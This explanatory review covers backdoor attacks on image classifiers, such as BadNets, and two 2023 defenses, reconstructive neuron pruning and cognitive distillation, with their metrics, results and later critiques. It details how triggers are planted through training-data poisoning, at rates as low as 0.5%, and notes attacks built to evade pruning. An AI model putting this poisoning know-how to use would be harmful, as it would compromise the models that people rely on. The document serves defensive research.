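# Reconstructive neuron pruning and cognitive distillation: backdoor defenses from James Bailey and his collaborators

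## Backdoor attacks and the authors of the two defenses

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model during training so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a planted pattern, called the trigger. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US street signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a special sticker on it. A yellow Post-it note was enough, and the classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on signs without a sticker.

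Gu and colleagues were worried about outsourcing. Training a large network is expensive, so many users send the job to a cloud company or download a network that somebody else has trained. A customer can test the network on a private set of images, but those images contain no triggers, so a backdoored network passes. Retraining the network for a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US traffic-sign network to recognize Swedish signs, it still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was in view.

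Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) looks for a backdoor in the units of a trained network, while cognitive distillation (CD) looks for it in the training images. Both defenses date from 2023. James Bailey, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, co-wrote the CD paper but not the RNP paper, whose authors include frequent collaborators of his.

### One attack in numbers

In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) used the BadNets attack as one of their tests. They started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of color photographs, each 32 pixels on a side, with 50,000 training images in ten classes. They stamped a 3×3 grid of pixels on 5,000 of those images and set their labels to class 0, "airplane". Then they trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on the whole training set in the usual way.

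The grid is the trigger, and "airplane" is the backdoor label. The poisoning rate, the share of training samples that carry the trigger, is 10% (5,000 of 50,000). The attacker needs no access to the training procedure. Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers match the labels, and on the 5,000 altered images the grid is the only reliable clue to the label.

Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly, and it came to 93.40%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that receive the backdoor label, and it came to 100%: a frog with the grid in it is an airplane, and so is a truck. A recent survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, writes the three quantities as

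$$\rho = \frac{|\mathcal{I}_p|}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{CA} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_{\mathrm{tgt}}]$$

where $\mathcal{I}_p$ is the set of poisoned samples among $N$ training samples, $f$ is the model, $y$ is the true label, $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger and $y_{\mathrm{tgt}}$ is the backdoor label. There is a small trap in the last formula. Even a perfectly healthy network answers "airplane" to pictures of airplanes, which make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images. Since Li and colleagues report success rates below 1% after some of their repairs, they evidently count only images from the other nine classes.

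In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained a different network on CIFAR-10 and measured a clean accuracy of 89.12% without poisoning and 85.43% with BadNets poisoning. A customer who had only the poisoned network could not see this drop, and would find 85.43% plausible.

An attacker also doesn't need a poisoning rate as high as 10%. In the RNP experiments, the BadNets trigger still succeeded 99.96% of the time with 500 altered images, or 1% of the training set. In the 2021 paper, four of six attacks had success rates close to 100% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% (250 of 50,000 images). Instead of adding a visible patch, some attacks blend a faint second picture or a wave pattern into the whole image, and others warp it slightly. "Clean-label" attacks leave the labels of the poisoned images correct, so a person who checks labels against pictures finds nothing wrong.

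### Two defenders, two questions

A defender's options depend on what they have access to. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish defenders who can inspect the training data from those who have only the model. CD belongs to the first case and RNP to the second.

The RNP defender receives a trained model, perhaps from a download site, and never sees its training data. The defender does have a small set of trusted clean samples, called the defense data, about 1% the size of the training set (500 images for CIFAR-10). The defender wants to remove the backdoor with as little loss of clean accuracy as possible, and to identify the trigger and the backdoor label. To find the neurons that link the trigger to the label, RNP makes the network unlearn the clean samples and then partly restores it.

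The CD defender runs the training but cannot be sure the dataset is clean. In *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) assume that the defender does not know the poisoning rate, the trigger or the backdoor label, and has no list of samples known to be clean. They relax the last assumption for a version that screens inputs after training, by giving the defender a few confirmed clean samples to set a threshold. The defender has to identify which samples carry the trigger. To do this, CD finds the smallest part of each image that is enough to keep the model's output unchanged.

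Finding poisoned samples and finding backdoor neurons are separate problems, even when the samples created the neurons. The owner of a downloaded model has no training images to examine, and the backdoor may not have come from poisoned images at all. Some of the attacks in the RNP experiments interfere with the training procedure, and one plants the backdoor by perturbing the network's weights. These attacks fall outside the CD threat model, in which the attacker can poison the data but cannot interfere with training. Pruning the right neurons repairs one network but leaves the dataset unchanged, so the next network trained on it will pick up the backdoor again.

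A correct list of bad samples also doesn't repair a network that has already learned from them. Retraining from scratch without those samples works only if the list is nearly complete. In their 2021 experiments, Li and colleagues set aside 1% of a CIFAR-10 training set in which 10% of the images were poisoned with BadNets. Every image they set aside was backdoored, but when they retrained a network on the rest, the attack success rate was still 100%, because nine tenths of the poisoned images remained in the training set. When they set aside 20% of the data instead, retraining reduced the rate to 11.21%.

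With extra work, the two approaches can still help each other. Huang and colleagues pass the images that CD flags to a separate unlearning step that repairs the model. Li and colleagues use the intermediate network from RNP to improve the detection of triggered images.

### Three earlier tools

Both groups compared their methods with older ones or built on them, and three of these come up repeatedly.

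*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, starts from a trained model and tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that, when pasted onto any image, makes the model predict that class. If the pattern for one class is much smaller than the others, that class is probably the backdoor's target.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests one input at a time by blending it with other images and checking whether the prediction changes. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, the model classified blended copies of a clean 8 as various digits, but it always classified blended copies of an 8 with the trigger as 7, the backdoor label.

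Anti-Backdoor Learning, the method behind the retraining experiment above, is for a defender who controls training. A network learns a trigger faster than it learns to recognize objects, so its loss (a measure of its error) drops early on backdoored images. Li and colleagues isolate the 1% of samples with the lowest loss after twenty passes through the data. Near the end of training, they raise the loss on those samples so that the network unlearns the trigger. With this defense, the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 3.04% of the time.

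The early drop in loss is not quite enough by itself to identify backdoored images. Only 26% of the isolated CIFAR-10 images were backdoored, compared with 100% when a further technique kept the loss on clean images from falling below a set level.

### How to score a detector

STRIP, CD and the isolation step of Anti-Backdoor Learning each give every image a score, which the defender uses to rank the images from most to least suspicious. Researchers commonly evaluate such a ranking by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored image ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

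AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when backdoored samples are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training images are backdoored, a poisoning rate of 5%, and the detector ranks 50 clean images first, then the 50 backdoored ones, then the other 900 clean ones. Every backdoored image ranks above 900 of the 950 clean images, so the AUROC is 900/950, or 94.7%. But a defender who works down the list has to go through 50 clean images before reaching a backdoored one. Catching all the backdoored images means flagging 100 images, half of them clean.

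AUPRC reflects this because it summarizes precision (the share of flagged images that really are backdoored) across all levels of recall (the share of backdoored images that the defender has caught). In the example, precision at the $k$-th backdoored image is $k/(50+k)$, and the average over all 50 is about 31%. Random guessing would score about 5%, the poisoning rate. If there were 950 backdoored images instead of 50, the AUROC would stay at 94.7% but the AUPRC would rise to 84%. Because AUPRC depends on the poisoning rate, AUPRC figures from experiments with different rates are not comparable.

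The example is close to a real result. Huang and colleagues ran STRIP against the BadNets attack on VGG-16, another common image network, with 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, and measured an AUROC of 94.82% and an AUPRC of 37.09%. Their main comparison uses AUROC and the AUPRC figures are in an appendix, but AUPRC is arguably the more useful measure for a defender who means to delete whatever the detector flags.

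### Who wrote what

Hanxun Huang, Xingjun Ma, Sarah Erfani and James Bailey wrote the CD paper. Ma was at Fudan University in Shanghai, and the other three were at the University of Melbourne. The RNP paper has seven authors: Ma, Yige Li, Xixiang Lyu, Nodens Koren, Lingjuan Lyu, Bo Li and Yu-Gang Jiang. All of them except Jiang had already written *Anti-Backdoor Learning* together, and RNP continues that line of work. Bailey did not co-write the RNP paper, but Ma co-wrote both papers, which came out in the same year.

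That author is Ma. Huang and colleagues also thank Yige Li for sharing several of the triggers in their experiments, so the tests of the two defenses are not entirely independent. ML Anthology's bibliography page *Bailey, James* lists papers that Bailey wrote with Ma, Koren and Jiang before 2023, and two from 2025 with Yige Li. One of the 2025 papers is on detecting backdoored samples in the data for CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned web images.

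Bailey worked on backdoor attacks before he worked on this defense. In 2020 he co-wrote one paper on using simulated natural reflections as triggers and another on clean-label backdoors in video recognition models. In a 2023 paper, he, Yujing Jiang, Ma and Erfani extended backdoor attacks to time series, using a generative network to produce the triggers.

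## Backdoor neurons: exposing them by unlearning and recovery

A defender who has only a trained network can run it, read its weights and disable parts of it. Pruning defenses assume that a backdoor depends on a fairly small number of units, called backdoor neurons, that link the trigger to the backdoor label. If the defender finds those units and sets their weights to zero, the trigger should stop working and the network should otherwise work as before.

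The neurons that defenders prune in an image network are usually filters, each a block of weights that slides across its input and responds wherever a certain pattern occurs. ResNet-18 has 4,810 such neurons and about 11 million weights, according to Wu and Wang in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021).

Li and colleagues describe training on poisoned data as learning two tasks at once:

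$$\min_{\theta=\theta_c\cup\theta_b}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta_c),y)+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_b}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta_b),y)\Big]$$

Here $D_c$ and $D_b$ are the clean and backdoored training samples, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\theta_c$ and $\theta_b$ are the clean and backdoor neurons. In practice, the two groups of neurons overlap. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, measured how much the loss on clean and on triggered images changes when a single filter is removed. Some filters, which they call hybrid, mattered for both. Pruning a hybrid filter weakens the backdoor but also lowers clean accuracy, so even a perfect ranking of the filters might not allow a repair that preserves clean accuracy.

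### Dormant neurons and sensitive neurons

Defenses differ mainly in how they identify the backdoor neurons. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) targets neurons that ordinary images leave inactive. The defender runs clean images through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and prunes neurons in order from least to most active until accuracy falls below a set level. This removes neurons that nothing activates, then those that only the trigger activates, and finally those that the network needs for ordinary images. The defender then fine-tunes the network by briefly retraining it on clean data.

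Liu and colleagues tried pruning alone on backdoored networks for recognizing faces, speech and traffic signs. When they stopped at a 4% loss of accuracy, attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Attack success dropped only after they had pruned 68% to 82% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, so idleness is an imprecise way to pick out backdoor neurons. It also fails when an attacker trains the network to use the same neurons for clean and triggered images. Liu and colleagues built such an attack and added the fine-tuning step to counter it.

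Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), by Wu and Wang, goes after sensitive neurons instead. They scaled the weights and biases of each neuron up or down by a limited amount, choosing the changes that most increased the error on clean images. Backdoored networks broke down sooner than a clean one, and most of their mistakes were the backdoor label, even though no image contained a trigger. ANP therefore learns a mask $m$, with one value between 0 and 1 per neuron, that keeps the network accurate both as it is and under the worst such disturbance:

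$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $w$ denotes the weights, $b$ the biases, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ the disturbances, which cannot exceed $\epsilon$. The constant $\alpha$ balances the two aims. Wu and Wang then prune the neurons that end up with small mask values, without fine-tuning. Using 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, they brought attack success below 1% for five of six attacks, while accuracy fell by an average of 1.47 points.

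### Unlearn, recover, prune

RNP also learns a mask from 500 clean images, but it breaks the network first. In the unlearning step, the defender reverses ordinary training and raises the loss on the defense data $D_d$:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_d}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),y)$$

Unlearning can change every weight in the network. The defender stops when accuracy on the defense data is close to chance, which is 10% for ten classes. This took 5 to 15 passes through the data in most experiments. Extending unlearning from 10 passes to 15 substantially lowered the final clean accuracy for four of five attacks.

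The defender then freezes the damaged weights, $\hat\theta$, and gives each filter a mask value that starts at 1. The recovery step adjusts only these values, on the same images, to bring the loss back down:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_d}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x;m\odot\hat\theta),y)$$

Finally, the defender picks a threshold $t$ and removes every filter whose mask value is no higher than $t$. The pruning applies to the original network, with weights $\theta$, and the damaged copy has no further use in the repair:

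$$f_{\text{repaired}}(x)=f\big(x;\,\mathbb{I}[m>t]\odot\theta\big)$$

### Why a low mask value should point to the backdoor

Li and colleagues argue that unlearning mostly damages clean neurons and spares the backdoor neurons, because the defense data contain no triggers. In their account, recovery can't restore the damaged weights individually because it adjusts only one number per filter. Instead, it repurposes the surviving backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean features, and the repurposed filters end up with low mask values.

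Li and colleagues removed or replaced one step at a time and found that the procedure needs both unlearning and recovery. Against BadNets, full RNP left an attack success rate of 0.20% and a clean accuracy of 92.22%. Pruning straight after unlearning, without recovery, also removed the backdoor but left an accuracy of only 40.5%. Recovery without unlearning left attack success at 100%. The pattern was the same for four other attacks. They also tried training the network on wrong labels instead of raising the loss. This worked less well, especially against an attack that uses a different trigger for each image, where 76.06% of triggered images still received the backdoor label.

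The level at which each step adjusts the network also matters. Li and colleagues tested all four combinations of weight-by-weight and filter-by-filter adjustment against the BadNets attack. When both steps worked at the same level, the backdoor features hardly changed. Unlearning by filter and then recovering by weight weakened the backdoor in the deep layers but not in the shallow ones. Only unlearning by weight and then recovering by filter removed it.

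None of this tests whether unlearning really spares the backdoor neurons. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, looked at that directly. For each neuron $k$ they added up how far its weights moved during unlearning:

$$\mathrm{NWC}_k=\sum_i\big|\hat\theta_{k,i}-\theta_{k,i}\big|$$

They did this once with clean images and once with triggered ones. The neurons that changed most in one case tended to change most in the other, so clean unlearning changes the backdoor-related neurons a great deal. The first premise is therefore wrong if taken literally. Li and colleagues had advised defenders who skip recovery to remove the neurons that change least. Lin and colleagues instead take the neurons that change most, set the weights that changed most within them to zero, and then fine-tune the model. On CIFAR-10, this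 left an average attack success rate of 2.18% over eight attacks.

A weaker version of the premise still holds. Lin and colleagues found that during clean unlearning the neurons' responses to triggered images rose, while their responses to clean images changed only slightly. The weights of the backdoor neurons change, but the backdoor keeps working and if anything gets stronger. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024), which uses clean unlearning as a general first step for other defenses, also relies on backdoor features remaining after clean unlearning.

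The second premise may be needlessly complicated. A mask value starts at 1 and cannot go higher, so recovery can only turn filters down. By the end of unlearning, the network gives clean images the backdoor label. The obvious way to reduce this error is to turn down the filters that push the network towards that label, which are the ones a defender wants to find. This reading fits both groups' results without assuming any repurposing, though neither group tested it directly.

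RNP's mask is an imperfect guide to the backdoor neurons. Lin and colleagues ranked neurons by how much their activation changes when the real trigger appears, and used this as a reference for comparing several other rankings. Ranking by weight change agreed with the reference better than RNP's mask did, whatever share of the neurons they selected.

### How many filters to prune

The threshold decides whether the repair works. Li and colleagues report what happened at different thresholds for a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor:

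| Mask threshold | Filters pruned | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0 | 100% | 93.40% |
| 0.50 | 5 | 100% | 93.39% |
| 0.60 | 11 | 95.50% | 92.84% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.80% |
| 0.70 | 41 | 0.20% | 92.22% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.17% |
| 0.80 | 178 | 0% | 86.92% |

Removing 41 filters, less than 1% of the total, makes the network safe, but removing only 23 leaves it dangerous. Removing 178 needlessly lowers accuracy by another 5.3 points.

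The defender sees only the last column. Between 23 and 41 pruned filters, attack success drops by 80 points, but clean accuracy falls by only 0.58 points, which would be about three of 500 defense images. Li and colleagues' rule is to keep pruning until the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable, in practice at about 2%. The rule works well in this example because a defender who accepts a loss of two points can prune 41 filters, whereas one who accepts only one point would have stopped at 23 and missed the drop in attack success.

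So the rule limits how much accuracy is lost to pruning, provided the defender can measure accuracy well enough, but it does not guarantee that pruning removed the backdoor. It also cannot show that there was a backdoor, because a defender who applied it to a clean network would still prune until about 2% of the accuracy was gone. Li and colleagues say that thresholds from 0.4 to 0.7 gave the best results across their attacks, but that range includes three values in the table at which BadNets still succeeded at least 81% of the time.

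Liu and colleagues noted the same problem with fine-pruning in 2018, and it persists. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) limits fine-pruning with a similar rule, allowing performance on clean data to drop by at most 2.5%. Benchmarks can hide the difficulty. BackdoorBench, a widely used test suite, picks ANP's threshold by looking at attack success on the test set, which a real defender cannot do. When Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, replaced this with a rule that does not use attack success, ANP's average loss of clean accuracy on networks without a working backdoor rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

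### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-12

Li and colleagues tested RNP against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet-12, a 12-class set of larger photographs. Every defense had 500 clean images. The averages were:

| Defense | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | ImageNet-12: attack success | ImageNet-12: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.34% | 93.54% | 93.89% | 88.98% |
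| Fine-pruning | 56.45% | 85.75% | 91.17% | 81.48% |
| ANP | 14.25% | 90.64% | 18.43% | 72.91% |
| RNP | 5.03% | 92.18% | 8.87% | 85.91% |

RNP had a lower attack success rate than ANP for 9 of the 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and for all five on ImageNet-12. It also pruned fewer neurons. For BadNets, for example, it pruned 41 and ANP pruned 94.

Much of the gap between ANP and RNP on CIFAR-10 comes from one attack, which makes the internal features of poisoned images collide with those of clean ones. ANP left it with a success rate of 74.75% and RNP with 1.80%. Without that attack, RNP's lead would be much smaller, with an average success rate of 5.3% compared with 8.7% for ANP. The attack is still a useful test because it deliberately mixes clean and backdoor features. Li and colleagues also designed two attacks to make backdoor neurons harder to expose. Against these, RNP left success rates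 of 13.22% and 18.09%, compared with 24.81% and 54.01% for ANP.

After the unlearning step, the damaged network gives clean images the backdoor label, so the defender can identify that label from the network's most common prediction. This identified the right class every time for all ten attacks that Li and colleagues tried, while Neural Cleanse, the older trigger-reconstruction method, ranged from 0% to 95%. However, all ten attacks used class 0 as the backdoor label. A damaged clean network would also have a most common prediction, so the prediction can help someone who already suspects a backdoor find its label, but it isn't evidence that a backdoor exists.

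### Where the repair costs too much

The main tests used poisoning rates of 8% or 10%. With fewer poisoned images, RNP still stopped BadNets, but clean accuracy fell. After pruning, it was 90.26% at a 5% poisoning rate, 84.8% at 1%, and 56.32% with 250 poisoned images, though fine-tuning raised the last figure to 77.29%. (The paper labels that last rate 0.05%, but 250 of 50,000 images is 0.5%.) Li and colleagues suspect that a weakly trained backdoor is harder to distinguish from the clean neurons. ANP did worse, with an accuracy of 14.42% with 250 poisoned images. This is a serious gap because those 250 images were enough to make the trigger work 99.18% of the time before pruning, and attackers have good reason to poison few images.

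RNP worked about as well on VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2 as on ResNet-18. On EfficientNet-B0 it also removed the BadNets backdoor, but clean accuracy fell from 76.74% to 65.62%. Li and colleagues speculate that small, efficient networks like this one have too few neurons to spare.

Surprisingly, extra defense data can reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues increased the clean set from 1% of the training data to 10%, attack success fell further for most attacks, but accuracy dropped from nearly 90% to below 30% in the worst cases, which were attacks whose triggers cover the whole image. They guess that unlearning on more data makes RNP more likely to prune clean neurons by accident.

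### Tests by other groups

Other researchers have since run RNP as a baseline for their own defenses, with less success. They include Lin and colleagues (2024) and Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. Both groups gave the defender 5% of the training data and used a poisoning rate of 10%. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

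| Tested by | Dataset | Attack success after RNP | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 29.28% | 91.34%, 88.99% |
| Lin and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | 0.02% | 56.22%, 32.24% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 62.65% | 93.73%, 93.56% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | GTSRB | 14.45% | 94.23%, 87.60% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | 11.24% | 62.16%, 53.77% |

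The worst figure, 62.65%, is probably a little unfair to RNP. Iwahana and colleagues used one fixed mask threshold for each dataset (0.7 for CIFAR-10) instead of pruning until accuracy fell. Accuracy dropped by only 0.17 points on average, so the 2% rule would have allowed much more pruning, though it is unknown whether that would have removed the backdoors. The same threshold worked against BadNets, where 6.90% of triggered images still received the backdoor label, but did almost nothing against four other attacks, three with success rates still around 90% and one at 99.93%.

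The CIFAR-10 results of Lin and colleagues are harder to explain away. Against an attack that blends a second picture into the image, RNP lowered accuracy by 4.71 points, more than the 2% rule allows, and still left an attack success rate of 79.74%. On Tiny ImageNet, RNP removed the backdoors but also reduced accuracy by two fifths. The larger defense set may be partly responsible, given what Li and colleagues found when they added data. The networks and some of the triggers also differed, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. ANP also did much worse in both groups' CIFAR-10 tests than in the RNP paper, leaving attack success rates of 36.53% and 49.34%.

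Lin and colleagues report that their defense left CIFAR-10 networks slightly more accurate on average than no defense, 91.70% against 91.34%. Xu and colleagues traced this gain to two of the eight attacks. For those two, the benchmark's settings never lower the learning rate, so the networks start out undertrained and any fine-tuning improves them. Without those two attacks, average accuracy is lower with the defense than without it.

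Uneven testing is a problem across the field. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025. About 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet set of 1,000 classes. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defense, and about 5% reported how long the defense takes to run. Most did not discuss how the defense affects a clean model.

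Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own with a selection of defenses that did not include RNP. Methods that worked on MNIST often failed on ImageNet, either leaving the backdoor in place or destroying the network's accuracy. The researchers used each defense's default settings, so their results probably understate what some of the defenses can do. When they repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, attack success varied widely between runs for more than half of the defenses. The RNP paper compares favorably with much of this literature in its range of attacks and its attempts to defeat its own method, but its main results give a single figure for each attack, with no indication of how much it would vary between runs.

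## Minimal patterns: finding backdoored images by what the model relies on

While RNP alters a network to find its backdoor, CD keeps the weights fixed and works on one image at a time. It hides as much of the image as possible without changing the network's output, and the part that remains is called the cognitive pattern. Huang and colleagues found that backdoored images usually have much smaller patterns than clean ones, and they use this difference to detect the backdoored images.

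### How CD extracts a pattern

For a trained model $f$ and an image $x$, CD learns a mask $m$ with one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

$$\min_{m}\;\|f(x)-f(x_{cp})\|_1+\alpha\|m\|_1+\beta\,TV(m),\qquad x_{cp}=x\odot m+(1-m)\odot\delta$$

Here $x_{cp}$ is the cognitive pattern and $\delta$ is a random color. A mask value of 1 keeps the pixel, 0 replaces it with the random color, and values in between mix the two.

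The first term penalizes any difference between the model's output on the pattern and its output on the whole image. The version called CD-L compares the logits, the raw scores that the model gives to every class, while CD-F compares the activations of a late layer. In both versions, the pattern has to reproduce the whole set of scores or activations, not just produce the right class.

The second term adds up the mask values, so it penalizes every pixel that the mask keeps, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\alpha$ is too high or too low, the masks of clean and backdoored images become hard to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, detection was stable for $\alpha$ from 0.005 to 0.05. Huang and colleagues suggest extracting masks for a few images and choosing a value at which the masks focus on the main object.

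The third term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring mask values. It favors smooth regions over isolated specks, which makes the masks easier to interpret but has little effect on detection.

CD adjusts the mask in 100 steps, filling the removed pixels with a new random color at each step. If the fill were always black, a pixel that was already black would look the same whether or not the mask kept it, so the second term would always remove it. Huang and colleagues tried a black fill on BadNets images, whose trigger is a small black-and-white grid, and the mask kept the white squares but not the black ones. It also lost dark parts of the animals in clean pictures. Any other fixed color would presumably cause the same problem for pixels of that color. When the color keeps changing, the output stays the same only if the mask keeps the pixels that matter, including dark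 ones.

### Triggers, saliency maps and Neural Cleanse

A cognitive pattern is the part of an image that the model needs to give its output, so it can differ from the trigger the attacker planted. The two are nearly the same in a BadNets image, but when a trigger covers the whole image, the pattern may include only part of it. Clean images also have cognitive patterns, usually centered on the main object.

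Saliency maps shade the pixels of an image by how strongly they affect the model's score for a chosen class. A related technique searches for the region whose removal would stop the model from classifying a picture of a cat as a cat. CD searches for a region that is sufficient by itself. These regions can differ. If either of two patches in an image is enough for the prediction, removing one doesn't change the prediction, but a minimal pattern needs only one. CD also doesn't require choosing a class, which is useful to a defender who doesn't know the backdoor label.

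Neural Cleanse, the older trigger-reconstruction method, also measures mask size, but it learns one mask per class instead of one per image. It can therefore identify a suspicious class but not a suspicious image, and its workload grows with the number of classes.

### Small masks from large triggers

Huang and colleagues first extracted masks from ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 11 different attacks. The masks for clean images were large and followed the main object. For the three attacks that use small patches or scattered pixels as triggers, the masks picked out the trigger. The other eight attacks change the whole image, but their masks were also small and consisted of scattered pixels away from the main object.

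Huang and colleagues tested whether such a small part of a trigger could be enough to create a backdoor. In each poisoned training image, they kept the trigger only where the mask value was above 0.05 and restored the clean pixels everywhere else. For the eight attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, the remaining trigger covered about 40% of it. Training on these images produced backdoors that worked about as well as the originals, and slightly better for three attacks.

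However, the test images still carried the full trigger, so the experiment shows that 40% of a trigger is enough to plant a backdoor, but not that the original networks ignored the other 60%. Huang and colleagues also don't report a comparison with a randomly chosen 40%, which would have shown whether CD had found the parts that matter or whether any large part would have worked.

They explain the small masks by proposing that the link between a trigger and its label is simpler than the link between an object and its class, so the network learns only the easiest clue in the trigger. They introduce this as a conjecture but later list it among their findings. The masks only show how little of an image is needed to reproduce the output. Repetition could also produce small masks, since a wave pattern recurs all over the image and any stretch of it might be enough. The detector can work even if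 this explanation is wrong, as long as backdoored images have smaller masks.

### The detection rule

To score an image, the defender adds up its mask values and flags the image if the total is at or below a threshold $t$. A defender who has some confirmed clean images can set the threshold from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their totals:

$$t=\mu-\gamma\sigma$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so its total lies between 0 and 1,024. Suppose clean images have an average total of 300 with a standard deviation of 80. With $\gamma=1$ the threshold is 220, and the rule flags an image with a total of 90 but passes one with 250. If the clean totals follow a bell curve, the rule also flags about 16% of clean images. Setting $\gamma=2$ lowers the threshold to 140 and the false alarms to about 2%, but a backdoored image with a total of 180 would pass.

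A defender screening training data has no confirmed clean images, so Huang and colleagues suggest flagging images whose totals are far below the mean or median of the whole dataset. This rule can flag images even in a dataset nobody has tampered with, because almost any dataset has some images well below the average.

### Detection results

The main experiments covered 12 attacks, three datasets and six network architectures, all at a poisoning rate of 5%. Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where Huang and colleagues ran 11 attacks on five architectures. They ran only BadNets on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, and BadNets and one other attack on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

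On the training images, CD-L had an average AUROC (the chance of ranking a backdoored image as more suspicious than a clean one) of 96.45%. The best of five older detectors, which looks for unnatural frequencies in an image, averaged 84.62%, a figure that covers only CIFAR-10, where CD-L averaged 95.55%. CD-L was not the best detector for every attack. On CIFAR-10, for example, STRIP scored 97.89% against BadNets and CD-L scored 94.03%. But CD-L's lowest average for any attack was 88.96%, while each of the older detectors fell below 70% at least once. CD-F was somewhat weaker than CD-L, averaging 92.66%.

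CD-L also remained effective when Huang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 10%, though its performance dropped slightly for four attacks at rates above 5%. Its average AUROC on test images was 94.90%.

The results look less impressive in the appendix, which reports AUPRC, the measure that reflects false alarms when backdoored images are rare. CD-L averaged 76.78% and the best older detector averaged 51.96%, so CD-L's lead is larger on this measure, but its rankings are far from perfect. Against the warping attack WaNet on ResNet-18, CD-L had an AUROC of 95.71% but an AUPRC of 37.00%.

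Someone who plans to delete the flagged images can more easily use two other numbers, the share of backdoored images caught and the share of clean images wrongly flagged. Abbasi and colleagues recommend that defenses report both. Huang and colleagues report them for test images, with the threshold one standard deviation below the mean. For WaNet on ResNet-18, CD-L caught 99.40% of the backdoored images and wrongly flagged 10.73% of the clean ones.

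At those rates, a defender cleaning a CIFAR-10 training set with 2,500 backdoored images would delete 2,485 of them along with about 5,100 clean images. That may be acceptable, because only 15 backdoored images would remain, but the list of flagged images would be poor evidence against whoever supplied them, since two thirds of those images would be harmless. The deletions may also shrink some classes more than others, because the clean images with small masks, which the network can classify from very little information, may be concentrated in a few classes.

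Missed images are a bigger danger than false alarms, and some results were well below the averages. With BadNets on a 101-layer ResNet, CD-L's AUROC was 74.10% and its AUPRC 12.78%, and it caught only 44% of the backdoored test images. At that rate, 1,400 of 2,500 backdoored training images would survive cleaning, nearly three times the 500 that were enough to create a working BadNets backdoor in the RNP experiments. On ResNet-18, CD-L caught every BadNets image. A defender who controls training could compare masks from several architectures, although Huang and colleagues did not test this.

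### Unlearning instead of deleting

Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates suspicious samples and then makes the network unlearn them, so it depends on isolating the right ones. Huang and colleagues replaced its isolation step with CD. They took the 2.5% of training images with the smallest masks as the suspicious set and the 70% with the largest masks as the clean set. They then trained the backdoored network for five more passes, raising its loss on the suspicious set and lowering it on the clean set.

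On average over 11 attacks and five architectures, CD-L's suspicious set contained a higher share of backdoored images than any other detector's. The repaired networks also had the lowest attack success rate.

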